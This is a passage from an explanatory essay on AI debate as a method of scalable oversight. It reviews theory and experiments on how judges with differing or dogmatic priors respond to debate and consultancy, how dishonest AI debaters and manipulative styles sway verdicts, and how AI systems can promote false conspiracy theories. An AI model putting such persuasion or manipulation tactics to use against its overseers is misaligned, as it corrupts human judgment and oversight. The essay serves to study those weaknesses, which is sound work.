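Acemoglu and colleagues show that very little uncertainty about a source can keep people from ever agreeing. To put illustrative numbers on their example, suppose Maya is almost certain that 80% of an endless series of reports will be right, and Tom is almost certain that 81% will be. Each allows a tiny chance that the reports are meaningless. If 80% of the reports turn out to be "unsafe", Maya sees what she expected from unsafe water and becomes nearly certain of it. Tom eventually sees that the shortfall from 81% can't be bad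 luck, concludes that the reports are meaningless, and goes back to his prior. Each can foresee something like this, so each expects to learn the truth and the other to miss it. If their priors were one third and two thirds, their final probabilities would differ by at least a third.

This probably isn't what divides the judges of a short debate, since nobody can tell 80% from 81% in a few hundred reports. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when the uncertainty is small enough, people's beliefs are close for a long middle period, when they have seen enough to outweigh their priors but too little to notice small discrepancies. Whether disagreement lasts also depends on the kind of uncertainty. In their main example, it lasts if people think large surprises are rare, but disappears if they think them extremely rare.

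In another of their examples, nuclear residue at three sites in a country would suggest a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere would suggest a faulty instrument. Similarly, a debater who presents a lot of evidence of one kind may lead the judge to doubt its source.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies the setting closest to debate. The parties know the facts and can withhold them, but can't lie about them. If their interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision maker needs little expertise or cunning to reach the decision that the full facts support, because whenever the decision is about to depart from it, one party stands to lose and reveals the facts. Kovařík and Carey prove a similar result in their own model. If the answer depends on no more facts than each debater has turns, either debater can reveal them all, and the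 judge reaches the right answer.

In this way, competition leads each judge to the decision that judge would make with all the facts. Every open-minded judge makes the same decision if the facts settle the question, but if the facts only make one answer more probable, Maya and Tom could know everything about the town and still disagree.

A debate with a few turns on each side meets some of the conditions for agreement:

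| Result | What it requires | In a short debate |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann | The same prior | Unlikely on a disputed question |
| | Common knowledge of final beliefs | Possible, if judges announce them to each other |
| Blackwell and Dubins | Agreement on what is possible | Common, but not universal |
| | Endless shared evidence | Shared but not endless |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Near certainty about what the evidence means | Unlikely when judges trust different sources |
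| Milgrom and Roberts | Opposed parties who know the facts | Opposed by design, but their knowledge depends on the question |
| | No lying, and time to reveal the facts | Only where the judge can check claims, and time is short |

### A judge whose prior is wrong

Unlike the comparison of judges so far, Kovařík and Carey's model has a correct prior, which is the distribution from which the state of the world is randomly drawn. An unbiased judge starts from this distribution. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts from a different distribution, updates it correctly on each revealed fact, and rewards the debaters according to the resulting belief. They leave the analysis to future work, but some consequences follow from the rest of the model.

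A judge's wrong prior matters only while relevant facts remain hidden. In the bridge example, the bridge was safe only if all 20 joints were sound, and the honest debater had time to prove only ten of them. A judge who gave each of the other ten an even chance of being sound wrongly called the bridge unsafe. A judge who thought each joint 99% likely to be sound would put the probability that all ten unproven joints were sound at about 0.90 and call the bridge safe. With 20 turns for each side, the two judges would agree, because they would have no joints left to guess about.

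The prior in this model covers entire states of the world, so it also includes the judge's views about which facts go together. One judge may think that a sound joint makes its neighbour more likely to be sound, while another thinks the joints are unrelated. They would then draw different conclusions from the same ten joints, even if they agreed on how often joints fail. A wrong prior can therefore affect what a judge concludes from the evidence as well as what the judge believes at the start. Kovařík and Carey suspect that, with a biased judge, bad outcomes that otherwise occur only in unlucky cases could become normal. One such outcome is a judge who changes sides after every turn.

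A judge can sometimes make up for a poor prior by noticing what a debater leaves out. If one of the joints had been cracked, the opponent could have shown it in a single turn. Instead, it spent ten turns on the paint, which suggests that no joint was cracked. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model misses this clue because it treats the revealed facts as if nobody had selected them. But the clue is useful only if the opponent would have found a crack, and judges may also disagree about whether it would have.

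### People with right and wrong beliefs about technology

Carro and colleagues measured how reading a debate affects people who start with a false belief. They prepared a true and a false general statement about each of ten topics, along with ten narrower questions per topic. A false general belief can make the correct answer to a narrower question seem unlikely. For example, someone who thinks that no aircraft can reliably fly faster than sound will tend to doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, although it did. Participants recruited online chose a general statement, then chose between two answers to one of the narrower questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Each participant then read one debate, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and answered the narrower question again.

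Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 of the 92 judges in the debate group). Nineteen judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four did the reverse. Among the 80 judges in consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group and so had more room to improve, but the direction of the changes is still encouraging. Consultancy changed judges' answers more often than debate did (about 43% of cases compared with 25%), without making them more accurate overall. It also raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68 after debate.

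Whether judges' general belief was true made a large difference to their initial answers to the narrower question, but almost none to whether a debate corrected the wrong ones. Among judges whose general belief was false, 13 of the 36 who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one, or 36%. Among those whose general belief was true, 6 of 18 did, or 33%. Accuracy rose more in the first group, from 20.0% to 44.4%, compared with 61.7% to 70.2% in the second, but the first group also had more mistakes to correct. With so few people, these results could be due to chance, and neither group's improvement is statistically significant by itself.

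Another 89 judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic, to test whether their general belief had changed. Those who began with the false belief got 47.9% of the new questions right, up from 31.3% of the questions they answered before the debate. Across all 89 judges, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. So the debates may have corrected some of the beliefs behind the mistakes, but the evidence is weak.

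### AI judges moving apart

Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges a true or false general belief in their instructions. After reading debates, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Changes of this size could be due to chance. The same pattern was much stronger in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose from 86.4% to 99.5% with the true belief and fell from 16.7% to 5.6% with the false one.

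This could happen in two ways. The judges may have taken the same arguments as evidence for opposite answers, as Maya and Tom did with the laboratory's reports. Or some debates may have favoured the false answer, and only the judges already inclined towards it accepted it. In the second case, a difference in priors would be enough to explain the result. Comparing group averages doesn't show which happened, but judges could read the debates in opposite ways. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater cited Concorde's commercial service. The other answered that a government can't ban something that doesn't work yet. A judge instructed to believe that supersonic aircraft don't exist could find this reply decisive.

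Other models behaved differently. With the false belief, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% and GPT-4o from 17.7% to 26.8%, and both also improved with the true belief. The judges were told to answer from the perspective they had been given, but also to revise it if the debate offered strong enough reasons. Some models may have followed one instruction more closely than the other, so it is unclear how much these results reveal about people, who weren't told what to believe.

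Consultancy made the two groups of Claude judges agree more but did not make them right more often. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among judges that started with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% among those that started with the false one. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 51.5% to 48%.

### Controversial claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges on claims about COVID-19, a subject many people feel strongly about. From 650 candidates they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o played the debaters in 448 debates and the consultant in 448 consultancies. It could cite relevant sources, and the judges could question it over three rounds. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and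 after.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Rahman and colleagues instead emphasise how much more accurate judges were after debate than after consultancy, a difference of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. The first difference is so large partly because consultancy misled the mainstream judges, and the second could be due to chance.

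Despite its more heated subject, the COVID-19 experiment is a weaker test than Carro and colleagues' of judges whose prior favours the wrong answer. Its two groups were almost equally accurate to begin with, so being a sceptic rarely gave someone the wrong answer to the claim they were judging. A person can be sure that masks work and still not know whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In Carro and colleagues' debate group, the starting gap between people with true and false general beliefs was more than 40 points. The COVID-19 result therefore doesn't show that debate works equally well whatever people believed beforehand.

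Debate corrected judges' wrong first answers less often when the judges were more confident in them. It corrected 61.5% of these answers when confidence was low (up to 40 out of 100), 50.0% when it was moderate, and 33.3% when it was above about 70. Bayes' rule predicts a decline like this. If confidence is read as a probability, someone who is 70% sure of a wrong answer needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 2.3 to change sides, while someone who is 95% sure needs a ratio above 19. But judges may also have been most confident about the most misleading claims, which would explain part of the decline.

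Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the confident mistakes, more than debate did, although this difference could be due to chance. But judges who were confident and right were also about twice as likely to switch to the wrong answer after consultancy (26.7%) as after debate (13.1%).

The judges were overconfident even after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, while answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25.

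### From averages to individual judges

If judges are right 70% of the time after a debate, they may all agree and be wrong about the same 30% of questions. Or 70% of the judges may be right about every question and the rest always wrong, in which case the verdict depends entirely on who is judging. Each judge could also have a 70% chance of getting each question right. The average is the same in all three cases, and it can also hide changes within groups of judges. For the Claude judges as a whole, accuracy barely changed after debate, from 52.3% to 50.8%, because one group's gains roughly cancelled the other's losses.

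In Carro and colleagues' experiment, each person judged one debate, so a wrong verdict might be due to the person, the question or the transcript. Rahman and colleagues had each judge assess several claims, which let them estimate the effect of belief while accounting for differences between people. After debate, the odds that a mainstream judge was right were 1.10 times those of a sceptical judge. The uncertainty range was 0.71 to 1.71, so a fairly large difference in either direction remains possible.

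A more direct test would have many judges read the same transcript and state a probability after every turn. If they differ only in their priors, each argument changes everyone's log-odds by the same amount. If the changes differ in size or direction, the judges disagree about how strongly the argument supports an answer, or which answer it supports, and more arguments of the same kind may not lead them to agree.

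Showing what happens when both sides argue as well as possible would also require better debaters. The debaters in both experiments followed written instructions and weren't trained to win, and those that faced human judges didn't know what the judge believed. Carro and colleagues allowed each side about 300 words and required it to stick to its assigned general stance. They describe their results as evidence about average arguments, not about the worst that a dishonest debater could do. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o, which is far behind current models.

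Rahman and colleagues tested debaters who knew the judge's background and beliefs, using AI judges given the profiles of the study's human participants. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when both debaters knew the profile and 77.3% when neither did. Letting both sides adapt to the judge therefore caused no visible reduction in accuracy in this test, although a system trained for many rounds against one kind of judge might find more to exploit.

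Stronger debaters could change the results in either direction. Of the 54 people who began Carro and colleagues' debates with the wrong answer, 35 still gave that answer at the end. Some of them may have needed only a fact that nobody mentioned, or a source they trusted. But some of the 19 who switched to the right answer might have switched back if the dishonest debater had found a better reply.

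## False beliefs that no argument can reach

Some judges who are still wrong at the end of a debate would change their minds if they heard a better argument, but there may be no argument that would persuade the others. A belief is dogmatic, for a given judge and protocol, if the judge would still hold it after every series of statements the protocol would permit without a turn limit. When a false dogmatic belief decides the answer, the honest debater loses even with best play.

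From the outside, a dogmatic belief looks much like several problems that a debater can address. In the earlier example of the town with unsafe water, suppose the judge keeps siding with Bob, who says the water is safe.

| Why the judge still answers "safe" | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|
| A very strong prior | More evidence of the same kind |
| Distrust of every source Alice has quoted | A source the judge trusts |
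| Denial of a premise both debaters accept, such as that water can taste fine and contain lead | An argument for the premise from something the judge accepts |
| A dogmatic belief | Nothing the protocol permits |

A judge's distrust becomes dogmatic if it extends to every source Alice could quote and every check the judge could make. Denying a premise is dogmatic if every argument for it rests on something else the judge denies. Whether a belief is dogmatic also depends on the debate's protocol. If a judge would believe only a test done in front of them, their belief is dogmatic in a text-only debate, but not in one where Alice can bring a test kit.

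### Certainty, and beliefs that explain everything away

Under Bayes' rule, no finite likelihood ratio can move a judge who gives "unsafe" a probability of zero, and therefore "safe" a probability of one, because the odds start at zero and zero times any finite number is zero. Evidence that could not exist if the water were safe has an infinite likelihood ratio, but zero times infinity is undefined, so Bayes' rule gives this judge no new probability.

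Few people are that certain of anything, but a judge can be almost as hard to move without giving zero probability to the truth. Suppose Nora thinks there is a 5% chance that the water is unsafe, an 85% chance that it is safe and the tests are honest, and a 10% chance that it is safe but somebody is faking the results to look exactly like those of unsafe water. With the earlier lead test, whose likelihood ratio is 20 if the results are honest, her probabilities change as follows:

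| Positive tests | Unsafe | Safe, honest tests | Safe, faked tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Any number | at most 1/3 | towards 0 | towards 2/3 |

Positive tests are equally likely whether the results are faked or the water is unsafe, so they never change the two-to-one ratio between those explanations. Nora answers "safe" no matter how many tests Alice presents, and Alice's evidence has persuaded her of a plot she first thought unlikely.

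Nora's belief isn't dogmatic yet. A test kit she bought herself might change her mind, because the fakers couldn't have tampered with it. Her belief becomes dogmatic if she decides that the kit's maker must be in on the plot, and would explain away anything else Alice could show her in the same way. It's easiest to expand the plot like this after the evidence is in. Before any tests, "somebody will make every result look like lead" is a very specific prediction and probably deserves a probability far below 10%. A vaguer plot, which might produce any results, wouldn't predict positive results as well as lead does, so positive results would count against it.

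### When the judge already believes the opening lie

In their list of reasons why debate might fail, Irving and colleagues ask whether any reply could succeed if one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. A debate follows a single line of argument, and the reply may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. They also mention belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion.

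Suppose Bob says the water is safe because it tastes fine, and the judge is sure that anyone can taste lead. Alice answers with a laboratory result, which is useless unless the judge accepts that instruments can detect what people can't taste. Bob knows they can, but gains nothing by admitting it. Alice can argue for the premise, perhaps by reminding the judge that nobody tastes the germs in bad water either. That takes a turn, and the judge may reject the comparison, and then she needs another premise. She may eventually find one the judge accepts, but she may run out of turns first, or no such premise may exist.

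One remedy Irving and colleagues suggest is a majority vote among randomly chosen judges, which helps only if most people don't share the false belief. Another is to give more weight to better judges, identified either by independent tests or by comparing individuals with a stronger signal such as the majority's verdict. Comparison with the majority would make things worse when a mistake is common, because it would give less weight to a judge who didn't share it. They also suggest training judges, and finding out which questions people judge badly so as not to rely on debate for those.

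Another suggestion is to instruct judges to decide what is known rather than what they believe. There is evidence that people score higher on science tests when the questions are worded this way. The new instructions might work even with a dogmatic judge, who could rule that chemists have established something without believing it.

They also expect strong debaters to learn to influence the judge's bias, which helps only if the bias is easier to reduce than to increase. They seem most doubtful about moral questions, and ask whether people can be argued out of moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. They propose an experiment on a subject where people's unaided answers are biased, to see whether the bias shrinks as debates get longer. To run it on moral questions, someone would first have to say which sentiments are wrong.

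### Whether it can be reasonable to ignore counter-evidence

A short argument, the dogmatism paradox, seems to show that anyone who knows something should ignore all evidence against it. The philosopher Saul Kripke devised it in the early 1970s, and Gilbert Harman discussed it in *Thought* (1973). Take a judge in another town, where the water really is safe:

1. The judge knows that the water is safe.
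2. If the water is safe, any evidence that it is unsafe is misleading.
3. So the judge knows that any such evidence is misleading.
4. People should ignore evidence that they know to be misleading.
5. So the judge should ignore any evidence that the water is unsafe.

Harman answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge. The judge may know today that the water is safe and no longer know it after a positive test, even if the test is mistaken. So the third step may no longer be true once there is a positive result to ignore. With the same test as before, a judge who starts out 99% sure that the water is safe should be about 83% sure that a first positive result is misleading, but only about 1% sure that three independent positive results are all misleading. A judge who starts out 100% sure would dismiss any number of positive results, so the argument works for that judge, but only because of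 a certainty that nothing about the water could justify.

Ignoring an argument is more reasonable when one would expect to hear a persuasive argument whether or not its conclusion was true. A teacher can show a child a neat proof that 1 equals 2, with a division by zero hidden in one line. The child can't find the trick but is still right to believe that 1 doesn't equal 2. If a skilled AI system could argue equally well for either answer, a convincing case from it is almost no evidence for its answer (a likelihood ratio of about 1). So a judge in a consultancy might reasonably discount much of what they hear. In a debate they have more reason to listen, because the opponent can point out hidden errors. But a judge who dismisses clever arguments out of habit protects their false beliefs along with their true ones, because both feel right to them.

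### Whether every bad argument has an answer

Some arguments for debate assume that an honest debater can always find a reply that works. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay about using debate to make up for the judge's own failings, states this assumption openly. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a proposal is bad enough, there is a way to explain to the judge why it is bad. The essay calls such an explanation a defeater.
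2. If an argument, including a supposed defeater, is bad, it has a defeater of its own, and so on at every level.
3. Training can reward debaters for defeating arguments and penalise them for making arguments that an opponent defeats.
4. So when both debaters are honest, neither can do better by switching to lies.

The essay replaces the zero-sum game with a different scoring system. The judge assesses each statement right after it is made, as if nobody will answer it. A debater gains one point for an apparently decisive reply to the previous argument and loses two points when the opponent makes such a reply. This scoring is meant to make conceding more attractive than defending one lie with another.

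The first two premises can be read in two ways, depending on what "defeater" means. If a defeater is a correct explanation of what is wrong, the premises are plausible, since somebody could usually state the false step in a bad argument. But debaters score only when the judge accepts the explanation. If a defeater is by definition an explanation the judge accepts, the honest debater scores, but the premises are false of any judge with a dogmatic false belief. The essay's defense of the first premise is a question about what it could mean to violate "our values" in a way that nobody could explain to us. This is a fair point about values, but it doesn't carry over to facts, since lead in the water harms even people who will never believe it is there.

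The essay uses the example of a person who asks what to do with $100 they have found. Suppose this person, who judges the debate, is convinced that magnetic bracelets cure infections, and one debater recommends buying one. The other debater, the critic, describes trials in which the bracelets did nothing. The judge thinks such trials are worthless, so this true objection doesn't change either debater's score. The critic could instead claim, falsely, that the manufacturer has recalled the bracelets. If the judge believes this, the critic gains a point and the judge keeps the money for a false reason, unless the first debater truthfully denies the recall, which takes two points off the critic. The best honest objection therefore scores no better than silence, while a lie might save the judge's money, even though the method isn't meant to teach debaters to lie.

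The essay does consider false objections that convince the judge at first. If every argument is open to such an objection, honesty is still an equilibrium, but there may be many others. The essay estimates that a true refutation is worth making only if it is more than twice as likely to succeed as the opponent's false answer. A true refutation has no chance of success with a dogmatic judge, so it never meets this condition. In a later note, the author concedes that if a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. The author would rather assume that such replies are harder to find during training. Experiments could test this assumption for particular judges and subjects.

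### How often people refuse to move

An experiment can show that a belief is not dogmatic by finding one argument that succeeds, but failed arguments don't prove that a belief is dogmatic, because the next one might have worked. Conspiracy theories are a good place to look for dogmatic beliefs, since believers often have a ready explanation for any evidence against them.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against their reasons over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20%, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Science* later issued a warning about the paper because the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently and the public dataset contained stray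 rows, as Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. In September 2026 the team released corrected data, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses included 2,044 believers and again showed a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

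In two further experiments with 2,193 people, reported in *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) looked for the cause by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. On a scale from 0 to 100, average belief fell by 10.9 points in the ordinary version, 11.9 when participants were told that they were debating the AI, and 9.1 when they knew that it would try to change their minds. It fell by only 3.8 points when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoning, which suggests that believers respond to evidence more than to a friendly manner.

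In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a drop of 1.4 points after an unrelated chat. A judge at 65.9 would still rule for the conspiracy theory, as would most of the people who began above the midpoint of the scale, since only 23.1% of them ended below it.

People who kept their belief weren't necessarily dogmatic. In the first experiment, excluding the version without facts, 1,058 people explained their reaction, and 474 had not lowered their rating. Some of them complained that the AI's answers lacked depth or evidence, and others thought it was biased or untrustworthy. If these were their real reasons, a better argument or a different source might have changed their minds. Trust in the AI made some difference, but even people with fairly low trust moved about 11 points more than a comparison group. People who called their theory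 very important to their worldview moved less than others (9.8 points compared with 14.7), though this gap could be due to chance.

Belief fell less when there were fewer facts to offer. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, 2026) ran similar conversations within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points in both cases, and by no less among strong believers than among others.

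Reflection can also weaken a belief without evidence from an AI. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, believers became less sure after a chatbot prompted them to reflect on their uncertainties, and so did people who reflected without a chatbot.

Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in *When Corrections Fail* (2010) that conservatives who read a correction became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for this backfire effect on 52 issues, with more than 10,000 people, and did not find it (*The Elusive Backfire Effect*, 2019). *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) uses "backfire" differently, for a correction that removes less of the misinformation's influence than it leaves. By that standard, a correction can backfire while making people's beliefs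 more accurate, which can make backfires seem more common.

People may also look immovable because nobody has given them a proper argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. A debate judge, who has agreed to hear arguments, is more like the second group. But the chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought, so the experiment measured how far opinions moved and not whether they became more accurate.

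### Movable in both directions

If Alice can talk a judge out of a false belief, Bob may be able to talk the same judge back into it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. An AI argued for the theory with some of them and against it with others. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The table shows how far belief moved in the direction the AI argued for, on a scale from 0 to 100.

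| AI system | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to support them. The other systems were about as good at misleading people as at correcting them, unless they had to stick to accurate claims. Even with that restriction, GPT-4o slightly raised belief in the theories by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Limiting debaters to verified quotations would therefore make a dishonest debater less effective but would not fully prevent it from misleading people.

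Some of the results favour the truth. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But these people knew that the first AI had misled them, and they heard the correction last, whereas a debate judge has to work out which side is lying and may hear that side last.

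Learning who has been right before helps people a great deal. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Arguments for true answers were more persuasive than arguments for false ones only among people who were already very confident. This is mildly encouraging for debate, since confident mistakes seem the hardest to correct.

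In all these experiments, people heard one AI system at a time. An AI system that argues alone can also overwhelm people with material. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters, mainly because they produced more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. A debate with equal word limits removes this advantage, but a dishonest debater can still fill its allotted words with whatever the judge is most ready to believe.

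## Reasoning biases that persist after rebuttal

A judge who has no fixed belief about the answer can still reason badly. They may trust a speech because it is long, overlook a contradiction, or rate an argument by whether they like its conclusion. Psychologists have documented many such biases, but most experiments measure how a bias changes people's answers when nobody points it out. In a debate, one side gains by pointing it out, so a bias causes a surviving error only if it still changes the verdict after the best rebuttal.

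### How to test for a surviving error

Suppose Bob defends a wrong answer and hides a gap in his reasoning behind confident wording. An experimenter could compare three versions of his debate with Alice (the percentages are invented):

| Bob's speech | Alice's reply | Judges who choose Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Ordinary | 40% |
| Misleading | The same ordinary reply | 50% |
| Misleading | The best reply to the misleading speech | 42% |

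Alice loses 10 points because of the wording when her reply ignores it, but only 2 when she answers it well. The case for debate depends on the 2-point loss that remains after a good reply, while most research on bias measures something like the 10-point loss.

To measure these biases, the experimenter needs a question with a known answer and an honest debater, Alice, who sees the misleading speech before replying. Alice must be free to name any error, including the judge's own ("you may trust this speech more because it is longer"). She must also be good at winning judges back, which an AI system can achieve through training or by selecting from many of its replies. Bob, the misleading debater, should then get a chance to answer, because both sides should argue as well as they can. The result still depends on the debaters, since a better reply might remove the last 2 points and a better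 misleading speech might restore some of the other 8.

Such an experiment would also need about 400 judges per version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the 10-point difference, and about 9,500 per version to have the same chance of detecting the 2-point difference.

Both debaters can exploit some biases. If judges favour long speeches, both will write them, and the advantage may largely cancel out. A bias towards the more intuitive answer doesn't cancel out, because only one debater is defending that answer. It therefore tends to produce systematic errors, which asking again won't remove.

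### Manipulated detective debates

Liu and colleagues tested whether a misleading style can win debates about short detective stories. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each described the case, argued for its accusation, and then rebutted the other. The researchers prepared one plain debate for each of four stories, plus 64 versions in which one side used a style meant to exploit a bias. The four styles played on people's attachment to first impressions, their trust in longer answers, their tendency to miss faulty logic, and their respect for technical language. Half of these versions were meant to help the side accusing the culprit, and half the other side. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

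On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant by itself, since only about a fifth of the judges saw each style. The experiment also couldn't show whether some styles work better than others. Longer speeches had the largest estimate, but they also contained an extra reason, so judges may have been responding partly to their content.

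The opponent never got to answer the manipulation, because Liu and colleagues rewrote only the argument and rebuttal of the side using the style. The other side's speeches stayed as they were in the plain debate, so the opponent was rebutting a speech that the judge never read. In the invented example, the 8.6 points correspond to the difference between the first two rows, and nobody has measured the third.

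The researchers also selected the manipulated speeches for effectiveness, but not the replies. Six AI models judged every debate, and the researchers kept a manipulated version only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. Otherwise they generated a new one. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to speeches chosen because they could sway a judge. Selecting speeches this way is a reasonable model of the dishonest side, because training would also favour whatever works, but training would improve the replies too.

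Some evidence suggests that a reply naming the manipulation would help. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side may be quicker to call it biased. Without help, only 30% of people identified the side and 11% identified the style. An opponent could tell the judge what to look for, but it could also make false accusations of manipulation, and the experiment doesn't show how well judges would tell true accusations from false ones.

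Among the 242 people who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This may be because better judges look for such evidence, or because the easier stories had more of it. If focusing on physical evidence does help, an honest debater can simply keep directing the judge back to evidence such as the footprints and the locked door.

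### Checking an answer one already trusts

People who expect an AI system to be right may look for reasons to agree with it. This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias* (2025, revised 2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied how it affects people who check an AI system's answers.

Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing transcripts from an influential experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. The experiment seemed to show that people can get good answers out of an unreliable model by questioning it. But on a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one. Accuracy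 was highest when they sent none. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model, a strategy that stops being useful once the model knows everything its supervisor knows. People probably also talk longer about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning the model made them less accurate. The reanalysis found no such pattern for questions about long stories.

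Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with 192 people. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban (an artificial language), and few participants could answer them alone. Each person answered four questions, talked to GPT-3.5 about each one, and answered again. They knew the model was usually right, and its direct answer was right on three of the four questions. Before the conversation, half of the participants read two arguments by a language model, one for each answer.

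After the conversation, people who hadn't read the two arguments were right 69% of the time, worse than the model's 75%. Those who had read them were right 73% of the time, which Recchia and colleagues couldn't distinguish from 75%. Reading both arguments made people defer less to the model. The odds they gave to its answer rose about threefold on average, compared with about fivefold for the others. People who had read the arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although this finding came from an unplanned analysis.

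In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 similar questions over several weeks. For every question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right three times out of four, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The lists didn't help, as people who had them were right 73% of the time and people who didn't were right 74% of the time. Always agreeing with GPT-4 would have done slightly better than either group. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

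More worryingly, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI."

This isn't always a mistake. If GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, and a search would expose 30% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, then an unsuccessful search should raise the probability that it is right to 81%. Someone who thinks the search would expose 90% of wrong answers will raise it to 97%. Overestimating how many wrong answers a search would expose would have a similar effect to confirmation bias, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

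Either way, an opponent could probably help a lot, because it could give the judge the contradicting fact that 20 minutes of searching had missed. Neither experiment tested this. The smaller one had two arguments but no rebuttals, and in the larger one nobody argued against GPT-4. Recchia and colleagues say their results may not apply to stronger methods, such as debates with several turns. But they knew of no published test in which an oversight method had helped human judges do better than they did with a leading model's own choice of answer.

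### Rating arguments by their conclusions

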